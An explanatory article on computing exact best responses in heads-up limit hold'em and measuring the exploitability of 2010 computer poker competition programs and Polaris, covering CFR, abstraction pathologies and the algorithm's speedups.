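# Exact best responses in limit hold'em and the exploitability of competition poker programs

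## How poker programs were built and judged before 2011

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. It is the smallest version of poker that people play competitively, and from the early 2000s it was the main testbed for programs that have to act on incomplete information. For years, the game was too large for anyone to calculate how much such a program would lose to an opponent who knew its whole strategy and played the best possible response. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gave the first practical method for doing so and applied it to seven programs from the previous year's Annual Computer Poker Competition. All seven could be badly beaten, although most of them had played each other nearly to a draw.

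### The game and its size

Before any cards are dealt, one player makes a forced bet, the small blind, and the other makes one twice as large, the big blind. Each player then receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards come next (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand from their private cards and the public cards wins. The small blind acts first before the flop but has the advantage of acting last in every later round.

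In limit hold'em, bet sizes are fixed. A bet or raise is one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds in the last two. Each round allows at most four bets, and the big blind counts as the first bet before the flop. Researchers give results in thousandths of a big blind per game (mb/g). A player who wins 300 mb/g wins 0.3 big blinds per game, or 30 per 100 hands. Johanson and colleagues cite a professionals' rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mb/g.

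The 2011 paper puts the game at 9.17 × 10^17 states, counting every way the cards and the betting can go. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, later gave a lower count of 3.162 × 10^17. By either count, a player can face about 3.19 × 10^14 distinct situations, almost all of them on the river. Before the flop, there are 1,326 possible private hands and 8 betting situations, which make 10,608 combinations. On the river, there are 56 billion card combinations, each possible in 5,670 betting situations.

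### What exploitability measures

A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, so they cannot tell apart game states that differ only in those cards. All the states that look the same to a player form one *information set*. A *strategy* gives the probability of each action at each of the player's information sets. Because the two seats differ, a program needs one strategy, σ₁, for the first seat and another, σ₂, for the second.

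A *best response* is the strategy that wins the most on average against a fixed, known strategy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Two-player poker is zero-sum (what one player wins, the other loses), so no opponent, even one who knows the strategy, can hold an equilibrium strategy below the value of its seat, which is the average result that seat gets when both players play equilibrium strategies. A strategy's *exploitability* is how far its average result falls below that value against a best response.

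There is a snag, which is that in 2011 nobody knew what each seat was worth. But whatever the first seat gains with perfect play, the second seat loses, so the two unknowns cancel when players alternate seats. That leaves the average of two best-response values:

$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = \frac{u_2(\sigma_1, b_2(\sigma_1)) + u_1(b_1(\sigma_2), \sigma_2)}{2}$$

Here b₂(σ₁) is the best response from the second seat to the program's first-seat strategy, and u₂ is what that response wins on average. The other term is the same with the seats swapped.

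A program that always folds loses 1 big blind per game in the big blind to an opponent who always raises. In the small blind, it folds at once and loses 0.5 big blinds. Its average loss is 0.75 big blinds per game, which gives it an exploitability of 750 mb/g. Any program with a higher exploitability would lose less in the worst case by folding every hand.

Exploitability is the most a program can lose on average, and actual opponents may win less. Computing the best response requires knowing the program's entire strategy in advance, including how it plays hands that it never shows. A real opponent has to infer the program's weaknesses from the games it sees, and may never find most of them.

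### Solving a smaller game

Most of the strong programs aimed at an equilibrium, since an equilibrium strategy needs no knowledge of the opponent. The full game was too big to solve, so their builders used a method that Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, calls abstraction, solving and translation. They merged similar situations to get a smaller "abstract" game and solved that. In the real game, the program looked up which merged situation it was in and played the solution for it.

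Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, kept all the betting and merged only cards. They ranked hands by the expected square of the chance of winning once the last card is dealt. Squaring favours hands that later cards will make much stronger or much weaker. A hand that is equally likely to end up certain to win or certain to lose scores 0.5, while one that stays at even odds to the end scores 0.25. They divided the ranking into ten equal buckets before the flop, then divided each bucket into ten again on each later round. The resulting game had 57.3 million information sets, about one for every 5.5 million in the real game. The program plays every hand in a bucket the same way, even if a good player would play them differently.

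Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to solve the abstract game, and it soon became popular among competitors. The algorithm has two players play the abstract game repeatedly. At every information set, it keeps a running total of each action's *regret*, which is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there than by playing as it did. Each addition to the total is weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point if the player were trying to reach it, hence "counterfactual". On the next iteration, the player picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or at random if none is positive. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that reducing these local regrets also reduces the player's average regret over the whole game, which falls at least as fast as one over the square root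 of the number of iterations. Once both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies over all iterations form an equilibrium to within 2ε, but this guarantee does not cover their latest strategies.

CFR's guarantee also applies only to the game on which it runs. After two billion iterations, which took less than two weeks on four processors, the ten-bucket strategy was exploitable by 2.2 mb/g inside its own abstract game. That figure assumes an opponent who also distinguishes hands only by those ten buckets. In the real game, opponents can tell a flush draw from other hands in the same bucket. Zinkevich and colleagues called the calculation for that game intractable in general and instead evaluated their program by playing it against other programs.

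### Tournaments and professionals

The Annual Computer Poker Competition (ACPC), which began in 2006 with five teams, made it routine to compare programs by having them play each other. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, describes how the organisers dealt with luck. Each pair of programs played matches of 1,000 hands, then played the same cards again with the seats reversed, so that good cards helped both sides. Even so, Zinkevich and colleagues estimated that a player with an edge of 10 mb/g would need more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

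The other problem with tournaments is that the results depend on which programs enter, and playing more hands does not fix this. In the 2006 bankroll event, BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 527 mb/g, Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1,168, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 190. These margins were many times their standard deviations, so luck does not explain the cycle. The University of Alberta's program Hyperborean beat all three and won the event.

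By 2010 the competition named two winners in each game, one for total bankroll and one for instant run-off. The total bankroll event added up each program's winnings against the whole field, while the run-off repeatedly removed the weakest program and rescored the rest until one was left. In heads-up limit hold'em, PULPO won on total bankroll and Rockhopper won the run-off, and neither made the top three in the other event, according to the listing by Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010).

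The Alberta group also tested its program Polaris against people. In July 2007 Polaris played four duplicate matches against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Each professional played a copy of Polaris in a separate room, and the human in one room received the cards that Polaris received in the other. Polaris won one match, drew one and lost two. A year later an improved version played six such matches against a team of limit hold'em specialists and won three, lost two and drew one. In *U of A computer wins poker competition*, Ho quoted the group's head, Michael Bowling, as saying there was "no question" that Polaris was now on the level of the best human players.

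The money won does not settle that, because neither event produced a statistically significant match result, according to Johanson, who helped build Polaris. His figures for 2008 put Polaris about 32 mb/g ahead over 6,000 hands, with a standard error that works out to roughly 34 mb/g. Waugh (2009), in *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, described the 2008 victory as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

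Johanson's thesis offers a better case for Polaris. Because the builders knew its whole strategy, they could score each hand for all the private cards Polaris might have held while acting as it did, not only the two it held. Combined with an older correction for luck, this reduced the standard deviation for a duplicate pair of hands from about 1,800 mb/g to between 560 and 780. By this analysis, Polaris outplayed its opponents in all four matches of 2007, the event it lost, and its lead was significant in three. A technical error had destroyed the records needed for one match in 2008, but Polaris came out ahead in four of the other five, again significantly in three. So Polaris was probably the better player both times, though only against those people and over 500 hands at a sitting. The 2011 measurements showed that a fully informed opponent could have won more than 200 mb/g against any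 of the strategies it used in 2008.

### Why a finer abstraction might be worse

Builders expected their programs to become less exploitable as they solved larger abstract games. Competition results seemed to support this, since roughly speaking, whoever solved the largest abstract game won each year. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested the assumption in a game small enough to measure exploitability exactly.

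Leduc hold'em has six cards: two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, one public card follows after a round of betting, and a pair beats a high card. The researchers solved abstract versions of the game and computed how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the full game. In a coarse version, where both players could tell a king from the other cards but not a queen from a jack, the solution was exploitable by 272.2 millibets per hand (a millibet here is a thousandth of the two-chip first-round bet). When both players could tell all three ranks apart, exploitability rose to 359.9, even though this version was a *strict refinement*, an abstraction that keeps every distinction of the coarser one and adds more. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game was more exploitable than the coarse solution, so the increase wasn't due to an unlucky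 choice among several solutions.

An even smaller game from the same paper shows how this can happen. One player picks a row, the other simultaneously picks a column, and the table gives the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player's best strategy is to choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees 5⅓ on average. Now consider an abstract game in which the row player has only B and the column player has only c. Its solution is B, which guarantees a nearly optimal 5 in the full game. If the abstraction is refined by giving the row player A as well, the solution switches to A, which earns 8 against c. In the full game, however, the column player can respond to A with d, which the abstraction leaves out, and the row player then gets 0.

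Adding options for the opponent can also produce a worse strategy. If the column player has only a and b, the abstract game has many solutions, including the true optimum. Adding c leaves a single solution, playing B six times in eleven, which guarantees less in the full game than any of the earlier solutions.

Waugh and colleagues also proved that a finer abstraction cannot make a player's strategy more exploitable if the opponent is left unabstracted. Solving such a game finds the strategy, among those the player's abstraction allows, that does best against its strongest reply in the full game. A finer abstraction only adds strategies to choose from, so the best one cannot get worse. This argument fails when both players are abstracted, because the solver then accounts only for replies that the opponent's abstraction allows. In 2009 the proof was little help for hold'em, which was too large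 to solve with even one player unabstracted.

It was unclear how much the Leduc results meant for competition programs. The researchers had not designed the game to produce counterexamples, and they expected similar results in larger poker games. Competition results suggested otherwise, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed. Waugh argued that solutions to larger abstract games tend to make fewer mistakes, meaning actions that are wrong against any opponent. Equilibrium-style programs win money when their opponents make these mistakes, so a program that made fewer of them could place higher in competitions while becoming more exploitable.

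Measuring a program's worst case exactly required computing a best response to it in the full game. In 2010, nobody had measured this for any serious program in the competition, and exact figures existed only for toy players. The 750 mb/g loss for always folding was easy to work out, and a poster on the Two Plus Two poker forum had calculated the figure for a program that always raises.

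## How the 2011 algorithm computed an exact best response in about a day

Finding a best response is much easier than solving a game, because one player's strategy is already fixed. In a 2011 talk, Johanson and colleagues estimated that computing an optimal strategy for heads-up limit hold'em would take four petabytes of memory and 1,400 processor-years. Computing a best response takes only a single pass through the game, but the game is so large that even one pass was impractical. Their algorithm gets the same answer as the full pass with far less repeated work.

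### The conventional method

Here, the opponent is the player with the fixed strategy, and the responder is the player looking for the best response. The responder knows the opponent's whole strategy but, as in a real game, cannot see the opponent's cards.

The conventional method walks through the game tree as the responder sees it, one private hand at a time. As it moves down the tree, it keeps a list of *reach probabilities*, one for each hand the opponent might hold. Each is the probability that the opponent is dealt that hand and then plays it in a way that leads to the current point. If the opponent raises 90% of the time with a king and 25% of the time with a two, the method multiplies the entry for kings by 0.9 and the entry for twos by 0.25 when it enters the raise branch. The responder's actions don't change the list.

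Where a game ends, the method multiplies the responder's win or loss against each opposing hand by that hand's reach probability and adds up the results. It then works back towards the start. At each of the responder's decisions, it keeps the action with the highest value. At the opponent's decisions and at card deals, it adds the values of the branches without weighting them, because the reach probabilities already reflect how likely each branch is. The total at the start is what the best response wins on average.

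This visits each game state only once, but Johanson and colleagues calculated that visiting all 9.17 × 10^17 states would take ten years even at three billion states per second. At the same speed, Johanson's lower count from 2013 gives a little over three years, which is still far too long for a calculation that researchers want to repeat for every new program.

### Walking the tree of public states

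The conventional method repeats a lot of work by looking up the opponent's reach probabilities again for each hand the responder could hold. These probabilities are the same for all of the responder's hands because the opponent cannot see the responder's cards. For example, the opponent raises with the same hands, and with the same probabilities, whatever the responder holds.

The 2011 algorithm instead walks a tree of *public states*. A public state consists of everything both players know, which in poker means the public cards and the betting so far. The paper's formal definition has three conditions:

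- Game states that a player cannot tell apart must belong to the same public state.
- Once two public states have separated, they cannot lead to the same public state later, so that together they form a tree.
- A public state cannot mix finished games with unfinished ones.

This tree is much smaller than the full game tree. On the river, one player can hold any of 1,081 hands and the other can hold any of the 990 that remain, so each public state covers about 1.07 million game states.

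The algorithm still carries the opponent's reach probabilities down the tree, but it now returns a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. At each of the responder's decisions, it picks the best action separately for each hand.

A small game shows how this works. Each player puts in one chip and gets a weak, middle or strong hand with equal probability. For simplicity, one player's hand has no effect on the other's. The opponent can check or bet another chip. After a check, the players compare hands and the winner gains 1. After a bet, the responder can fold and lose 1, or call and win or lose 2. Equal hands tie.

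Suppose the opponent bets 60% of its weak hands, 90% of its middle hands and 30% of its strong ones. Each kind of hand comes up a third of the time, so the reach probabilities after a bet are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Responder's hand | Value of calling | Value of folding | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −0.8 | −0.6 | Fold |
| Middle | 0.2 | −0.6 | Call |
| Strong | 1.0 | −0.6 | Call |

With a weak hand, for example, calling ties with probability 0.2 and loses 2 with probability 0.4, which comes to −0.8. Folding loses 1, but the opponent bets only 60% of the time, so it comes to −0.6.

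The algorithm passes back the best value for each hand: −0.6, 0.2 and 1.0. If the opponent checks instead, the reach probabilities are 0.133, 0.033 and 0.233, and the showdown is worth −0.267, −0.1 and 0.167 to the three hands. Adding the two branches gives −0.867, 0.1 and 1.167. The responder gets each hand a third of the time, so the best response wins the average of these totals, about 0.133 chips per game.

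The responder has to choose one action for each of its own hands without knowing the opponent's hand. If the calculation let it choose separately for each opposing hand, it would call with a weak hand against another weak hand and fold against the rest, losing only 0.4. That would be the value of playing with the opponent's cards face up, and it would overstate how exploitable the opponent's strategy is.

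In this game, the conventional method would look up the opponent's betting probabilities three times, once for each of the responder's hands. In hold'em, the responder can have up to 1,326 hands in a public state, and one lookup can replace the separate lookups for all of them. These lookups can be slow because a competition program's strategy may take up many gigabytes and be stored on disk. The method does the same arithmetic in a different order, so the total saving depends on how much of the running time the lookups take. Johanson and colleagues estimated that the change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

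### Evaluating showdowns in one pass

Even with the public tree, each showdown requires a lot of arithmetic. Once all five public cards are dealt, the other 47 cards make 1,081 possible two-card hands, so comparing each of the responder's hands with each of the opponent's takes more than a million comparisons. The work is O(n²), meaning it grows with the square of the number of hands, n.

Martin Zinkevich and Kevin Waugh found a way to value all the hands at a showdown in O(n) time, which means the work grows in proportion to the number of hands. The payoff depends on which hand is stronger, but not on how much stronger it is. To value a hand, the algorithm therefore needs only the total reach probability of the weaker opposing hands and that of the stronger ones. It subtracts the second total from the first and multiplies the result by the amount at stake.

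The algorithm sorts the hands by strength and goes through them once from the bottom, updating both totals as it goes. In the small game, after a bet and a call, the weaker total starts at 0 and the stronger total at 0.6. The steps are:

1. **Weak hand:** Remove the 0.2 that ties from the stronger total, which leaves 0.4. Calling is worth 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8.
2. **Middle hand:** Add that 0.2 to the weaker total, and remove the 0.3 that now ties from the stronger total, which leaves 0.1. Calling is worth 2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.2.
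3. **Strong hand:** Add the 0.3 to the weaker total, which makes 0.5, and remove the last 0.1 from the stronger total. Calling is worth 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1.0.

Sorting the hands takes somewhat more than O(n) work, but their order depends only on the public cards. The algorithm can therefore sort them once, when the river card appears, and reuse the order for all nine ways the last betting round can lead to a showdown.

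In real poker, the players draw from the same deck. If the responder holds the ace of spades, the opponent cannot have it, so the totals include some impossible hands. The algorithm corrects the totals by inclusion-exclusion. It subtracts the probability of all opposing hands that contain the responder's first card, then does the same for the second card. Both subtractions include the hand made up of those two cards, so the algorithm adds its probability back once.

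Suppose each strength in the small game now covers several two-card hands, and the responder has a hand of middle strength. The figures in the middle three rows are invented for illustration.

| Opponent's hands | Weaker | Equal | Stronger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hands | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| With the responder's first card | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| With the responder's second card | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
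| With both cards | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Possible hands | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Calling is now worth 2 × (0.12 − 0.08) = 0.08 instead of 0.2, and folding loses 0.38 instead of 0.6. The hand containing both cards is the responder's own, so it always ties. Adding it back therefore doesn't change the value of a showdown, but it does change the value when someone folds, because that value depends on the total for all possible hands.

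These corrections need not slow the calculation down much. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) use the same sorted pass in a no-limit hold'em solver. They store totals for all hands together, for each card and for each hand, so a correction takes the same few steps however many hands there are.

In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found the new evaluation 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair. The speedup is much smaller than the drop from a million comparisons to about a thousand hands, presumably because each step involves more work.

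Other games allow similar shortcuts if their payoffs have a suitable structure. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Approximation through Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) describes one for Bluff, a game in which players bid on how many of all the hidden dice show a given face. When a player challenges the last bid, only the number of matching dice matters. If the bid is three fives and the responder has one, the bid holds only if the opponent has at least two. When each player has two dice, the algorithm can group the opponent's 21 possible rolls by whether they have zero, one or two matching dice, and work with three totals instead.

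### Merging suits

No suit in poker outranks another, so many situations differ only in their suits. Before any public cards appear, the two of hearts is worth as much as the two of spades. If the three of spades comes on the flop, the two cards are no longer equal, but the two of spades is worth what the two of hearts would have been worth if the three of hearts had come instead.

The algorithm therefore examines only one version of each set of equivalent public cards and weights its value by the number of versions in the set. Of the 22,100 possible flops, only 1,755 differ in more than the names of the suits. A flop of three different ranks in three different suits has 24 versions, while one with the same ranks all in one suit has four. Merging equivalent cards makes the public tree for the whole game 21.5 times smaller.

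The shortcut gives the right answer only if the opponent's strategy also treats the suits as interchangeable. If a program played a flush draw in hearts more aggressively than the same draw in spades, checking one suit would not show how it played the other. Programs that group hands by their chance of winning would normally meet this condition, because renaming the suits doesn't change those chances.

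### Splitting the work

Even with these savings, the calculation takes a single processor months. Public states form a tree, so branches share no states after they split. To compute a branch's values, a processor needs only the opponent's strategy and its reach probabilities at the start of the branch. Different processors can therefore handle different branches without exchanging information as they work.

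Johanson and colleagues split the game at the flop. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and each can be followed by any of the 1,755 distinct flops, which gives 12,285 separate subgames, or 24,570 for both seats. Each subgame took about four and a half minutes on average, for a total of 76 processor-days. With 72 processors, the researchers could finish in just over a day. Combining the results over the first betting round took less than another minute.

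Multiplying the separate speed-ups would not give a valid overall figure, because the factor of 110 is an estimate and 7.7 compares two ways of evaluating the end of a game, not two complete runs. Using more processors also shortens the wait without reducing the total work. The computation took 76 processor-days, which was little enough to repeat, and the researchers used about ten processor-years to evaluate more than three dozen strategies.

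### What the method requires

The algorithm needs a fixed strategy's action probabilities at every point the responder could reach. Even a long record of past games would not provide these, because a best response may lead to situations that ordinary opponents rarely reach. Johanson had to work with the programmers of the 2010 competition programs to run the measurements.

A program that changes how it plays as it learns about its opponent has no single fixed strategy to test. In 2008, for instance, Polaris could choose among several strategies. The algorithm could measure each one, but not the rule for switching between them.

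The algorithm requires no information about how a program's builders produced its strategy or what abstraction they used. At each of the responder's decisions, it finds the best action, passes that action's value up the tree, and can then discard the choice. It therefore doesn't have to store the best response, which would specify an action at every one of the responder's information sets.

### Why the result is exact

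The best-response calculation covers every possible deal and every sequence of bets, each weighted by its probability, so unlike a match between two programs, it doesn't depend on a sample of cards. The responder can also distinguish between all strategically different hands, including those that the program under test treats as the same.

None of the four speed-ups introduces an approximation. The public tree changes only the order of the arithmetic, and the sorted pass gives the same showdown values as comparing every pair of hands. Merging suits leaves the answer unchanged for any strategy that treats suits alike, and splitting the work affects only which processor does which part. The only numerical error comes from rounding when the computer stores decimal numbers.

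A programming mistake could still make the answer wrong, so an independent check was useful. The researchers found that a program that always raises loses 3,697.69 mb/g to a best response, which matched the 2007 figure from the Two Plus Two forum after they converted the units.

The match is good evidence that the code handled the betting rules, showdowns and shared cards correctly. It is weaker evidence that the code handled the reach probabilities correctly, because a program that raises with every hand reveals nothing about its cards by raising. The always-raise check does not test whether the code correctly tracked how a serious program bets some hands more often than others.

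## What the 2011 measurements found

Five programmers from outside the University of Alberta let Johanson run the best-response calculation on programs they had entered in the 2010 competition, and he added two of Alberta's own. Johanson and colleagues published the results next to each program's average winnings against Rockhopper, the run-off winner.

| Program | Builder | Against Rockhopper (mb/g) | Exploitability (mb/g) |
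|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | University of Alberta | −3 ± 2 | 135.427 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | University of Alberta | −1 ± 4 | 141.363 |
| GGValuta | Mihai Ciucu | −7 ± 2 | 237.330 |
| Rockhopper | David Lin | 0 | 300.032 |
| GS6.IRO | Carnegie Mellon University | −37 ± 6 | 318.465 |
| PULPO | Marv Andersen | −9 ± 2 | 399.387 |
| Littlerock | Rod Byrnes | −77 ± 5 | 421.850 |

IRO and TBR mark the versions for the instant run-off and total bankroll events. The match results have 95% confidence intervals, while the exploitability figures are exact. The table includes only seven of the programs that competed and omits, for example, Sartre, which came third on total bankroll.

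For scale, a program that always folds loses 750 mb/g to a best response, one that always calls loses 1,163, and one that tosses a coin between calling and raising loses 2,407. Even Littlerock loses only a little over half as much as the program that always folds. But a strong professional aims to win 50 mb/g, and a best response would win 2.7 times that from Hyperborean.IRO and more than eight times that from Littlerock.

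### Close matches, very different worst cases

Five of the seven programs, counting Rockhopper itself, scored within 9 mb/g of one another against Rockhopper, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mb/g.

Neither champion was the least exploitable program. Rockhopper won the run-off with an exploitability of 300, and PULPO won on total bankroll with 399. The Computer Poker Research Group lists the top three in the run-off as Rockhopper, GGValuta and Hyperborean, which is also their order from most to least exploitable. Rockhopper's wins over the other two were small but larger than the margin of error. GGValuta's lead over Hyperborean in their match was within the margin, so their order may be luck.

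These results are consistent with each other because a match gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a program plays σ and its opponent plays τ, and they alternate seats. In each seat, the best response to σ wins at least as much as τ does, so

$$\varepsilon(\sigma) \ge \frac{u_2(\sigma_1, \tau_2) + u_1(\tau_1, \sigma_2)}{2}$$

A program's exploitability is at least as large as any opponent's average winnings against it. A program that loses 125 mb/g to one opponent is therefore exploitable by at least 125 mb/g, but one that breaks even against every opponent it has played could still be exploitable by any amount.

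Johanson later published more match results, which show how far a program's losses can fall below its exploitability. Littlerock lost 125 mb/g to PULPO, about 30% of what a best response would have won. PULPO's worst result against the other measured programs was a loss of 9 mb/g to Rockhopper, while a best response would have won 399 mb/g against PULPO. Rockhopper didn't lose to any of them, so its match results showed no sign that it could be exploited. Most of these programs were approximating an equilibrium, so they did not try to find each other's weaknesses.

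Heavy losses were still a sign of high exploitability. GS6 and Littlerock, the only two programs that lost clearly to the rest, were more exploitable than every other program except PULPO.

PULPO differs from the other programs because its builder was not aiming for an equilibrium. It played a *pure strategy*, which always takes the same action in the same situation. The builder accepted a worse result against the strongest possible opponent in return for winning more from weak ones. In a table of results from Johanson and colleagues' 2011 talk, PULPO lost to Rockhopper, GGValuta and Hyperborean by at most 7 mb/g each. But it won 125 mb/g against Littlerock, while Rockhopper and GGValuta each won 77 and Hyperborean won 70. Adding up each program's results against the other five in the table puts PULPO first with 147 mb/g and Rockhopper second with 130. The real event had a larger field, but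 it was also decided by adding up each program's results against the others.

### Polaris and the altered payoffs

The researchers also measured the five strategies, each named after a colour, that Polaris used against professionals in 2008. Pink was an ordinary solution to an abstract game. Polaris's builders made the other four by changing the game's payoffs before solving it, which they called tilting the game.

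| Strategy | Information sets | Change to the payoffs | Exploitability (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 266 million | None | 235.294 |
| Orange | 266 million | All wins pay 7% more | 227.457 |
| Peach | 266 million | Wins by a fold pay 7% more | 228.325 |
| Red | 115 million | Showdown losses cost 7% less | 257.231 |
| Green | 115 million | Showdown losses cost 7% less, wins by a fold pay 7% less | 263.702 |
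| Reference (not in Polaris) | 115 million | None | 266.797 |

The exploitability of Polaris as a whole is unknown, because it switched between its five strategies during a match, using the hands played so far to estimate which would do best against that opponent. Switching could have made Polaris less exploitable, since an opponent who doesn't know which strategy is in use can't tailor a reply to it. It could also have made Polaris more exploitable if an opponent who understood the switching rule had steered it towards the strategy that was easiest to beat.

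Strategies were tilted because poker players regard aggression as profitable against weak opponents, even when it is a mistake in theory. Overvaluing wins or undervaluing losses makes a program bet and raise more. The 2007 match gave some support for this approach. Polaris's only win came with a tilted strategy, and Johanson reports that Laak and Eslami found it much harder to play against than the equilibrium strategy, which used a card abstraction four times as large.

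All four tilted strategies were slightly less exploitable than the ordinary solution to an abstract game of the same size, although one would expect tilting to make them more exploitable. To investigate, Johanson and colleagues varied the winner's payoff in one of their smaller abstractions from 25% below normal to 25% above. With normal payoffs, the solution was exploitable by 267.2 mb/g. A 4% bonus reduced this to 261.2, and a 7% bonus to 261.4.

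That is an improvement of only about 2%, too small to be much use for building safer programs. It is more interesting as a sign that the solution to an abstract game isn't the least exploitable strategy the abstraction allows. The researchers suggested that the tilt might hide some of the errors that abstraction introduces, but they had no firm explanation.

### Larger abstract games and longer runs

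The Leduc hold'em results had given builders reason to worry that their larger abstract games were making their programs more exploitable. The 2011 experiments mostly dispelled that worry for limit hold'em.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the same method of grouping hands, by the expected square of the chance of winning, and increased the number of buckets from 5 to 12. Two of the comparisons were strict refinements, which had sometimes increased exploitability in Leduc hold'em. The ten-bucket version split each bucket of the five-bucket version in two by average chance of winning, and the twelve-bucket version split the six-bucket version in the same way. Exploitability fell slightly as the abstract game grew.

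The researchers then compared four ways of grouping hands, using abstract games with a wider range of sizes, up to several hundred million information sets. The first was the method used in the earlier experiment. The other three used *imperfect recall*, which lets a program forget how it classified its hand on earlier rounds and use the memory for finer distinctions in the current one. Two of them also used k-means clustering, which groups hands with similar expected values and similar potential to improve. For all four methods, larger abstract games produced less exploitable strategies, with diminishing returns.

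Alberta's own programs followed the same trend between 2007 and 2010, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of size because the group also changed its abstraction methods and improved its solver during those years.

Johanson and colleagues concluded that the Leduc problem did not seem common in the types and sizes of abstraction that people used for limit hold'em. The evidence supports little more than that, because it includes only two strict refinements, and a finer abstraction can still, in theory, produce a worse strategy. But a builder who had been solving larger and larger games since 2006 had probably been making progress.

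The measurements also showed that running CFR for longer could make a strategy more exploitable in the real game. CFR gets steadily closer to an equilibrium of the abstract game, so builders had good reason to run it for as long as they could. The researchers took two abstractions of equal size, one of them the ten-bucket kind from the original CFR work, and measured the strategy at intervals over as many as eight billion iterations. Exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling.

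The researchers call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model whose predictions on new data get worse as it fits its training data more closely. Here, the abstract game corresponds to the training data. Later iterations presumably tune the strategy to opponents who see only the buckets, and some of that tuning creates weaknesses that an opponent who sees the actual cards can exploit.

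The original ten-bucket strategy had looked nearly perfect in its abstract game, where it was exploitable by only about 2 mb/g, but strategies from that kind of abstraction were exploitable by more than 200 mb/g in the real game. Almost all of the remaining weakness came from the abstraction, so running the solver for longer could not remove it. Before 2011, builders also had no way of knowing when to stop running the solver.

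### How much exploitability says about strength

Johanson and colleagues saw their results as consistent progress towards an unexploitable program. They also thought that an opponent who didn't know Hyperborean's complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win even 135 mb/g from it, but they didn't test this. Johanson is blunter about Polaris in his thesis, calling it "shockingly exploitable by human standards" despite its professional-level play.

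These judgements are compatible, but the human standard is a slightly odd one. The 50 mb/g that a professional aims for is a win rate against actual opponents, whereas the 227 to 264 mb/g for Polaris's strategies is what a perfectly informed opponent would win against them. Nobody can calculate the same figure for a professional, because that would require writing down what the person would do in every possible situation. The professionals who played Polaris may have been more exploitable than it was.

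Actual opponents did far worse against the programs than the theoretical best response. Between 2007 and 2009, the Alberta group let visitors to Poker Academy Online, a play-money site, play against its programs. Polaris 2008 won 120 ± 14 mb/g over about 530,000 games. Its opponents were mostly casual players with no money at stake, so the result is weak evidence of what a determined professional could do.

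The same site also provided an example of how much an opponent can learn from game records alone. Johanson and his colleagues used a million games to model the human players as if they were one person, then built a program to exploit that model while limiting its own risk. It won 341 ± 59 mb/g, nearly three times as much as Polaris, despite using a much cruder representation of the cards. Johanson notes that this was not a controlled experiment, since different people may have played the two programs. Amateurs are also easier to exploit than Hyperborean. Still, an opponent clearly doesn't need to know a whole strategy to exploit much of its weakness.

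The most developed criticism of exploitability as a measure came from the same research group. Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, argues that it is too pessimistic because it measures how much a program loses in the worst case but not how likely the program is to meet that case. An earlier version of the argument appears in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014). Bowling also co-wrote the 2011 paper.

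Davis's simplest example compares two of the trivial programs, one that always raises and one that always folds. The program that always raises is almost five times as exploitable, but it loses the most it can only against an opponent who plays every hand exactly right. The program that always folds loses the most it can against any opponent who doesn't fold first.

Davis cites an experiment in which Waugh solved many abstractions of Leduc hold'em and played the solutions against each other. Exploitability correlated only weakly with final ranking, at 0.15 when Waugh ranked the strategies by total bankroll and 0.30 when he used a run-off. Ranking correlated much more strongly with the most that a strategy can lose to an opponent playing an equilibrium, at 0.84 and 0.87, but computing that measure is at least as hard as solving the full game. Rockhopper's victory over three less exploitable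 programs also suggests that exploitability predicts results poorly.

Johanson also reports results for lopsided abstractions, in which one player sees the cards in more detail than the other. The better-informed player's solution tends to be more exploitable but also to win more from a wide range of weaker opponents. The other player's solution is safer but wins less, because a player who prepares for a very capable opponent becomes cautious and gives up bets that would have made money against most people.

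Davis proposed a family of tests between an ordinary match and exploitability. In each test, the opponent chooses whichever strategy from a fixed set does best against the program. The result is an ordinary match if the set contains one strategy, and exploitability if it contains every strategy. Any set in between represents an opponent with limited ability to exploit the program.

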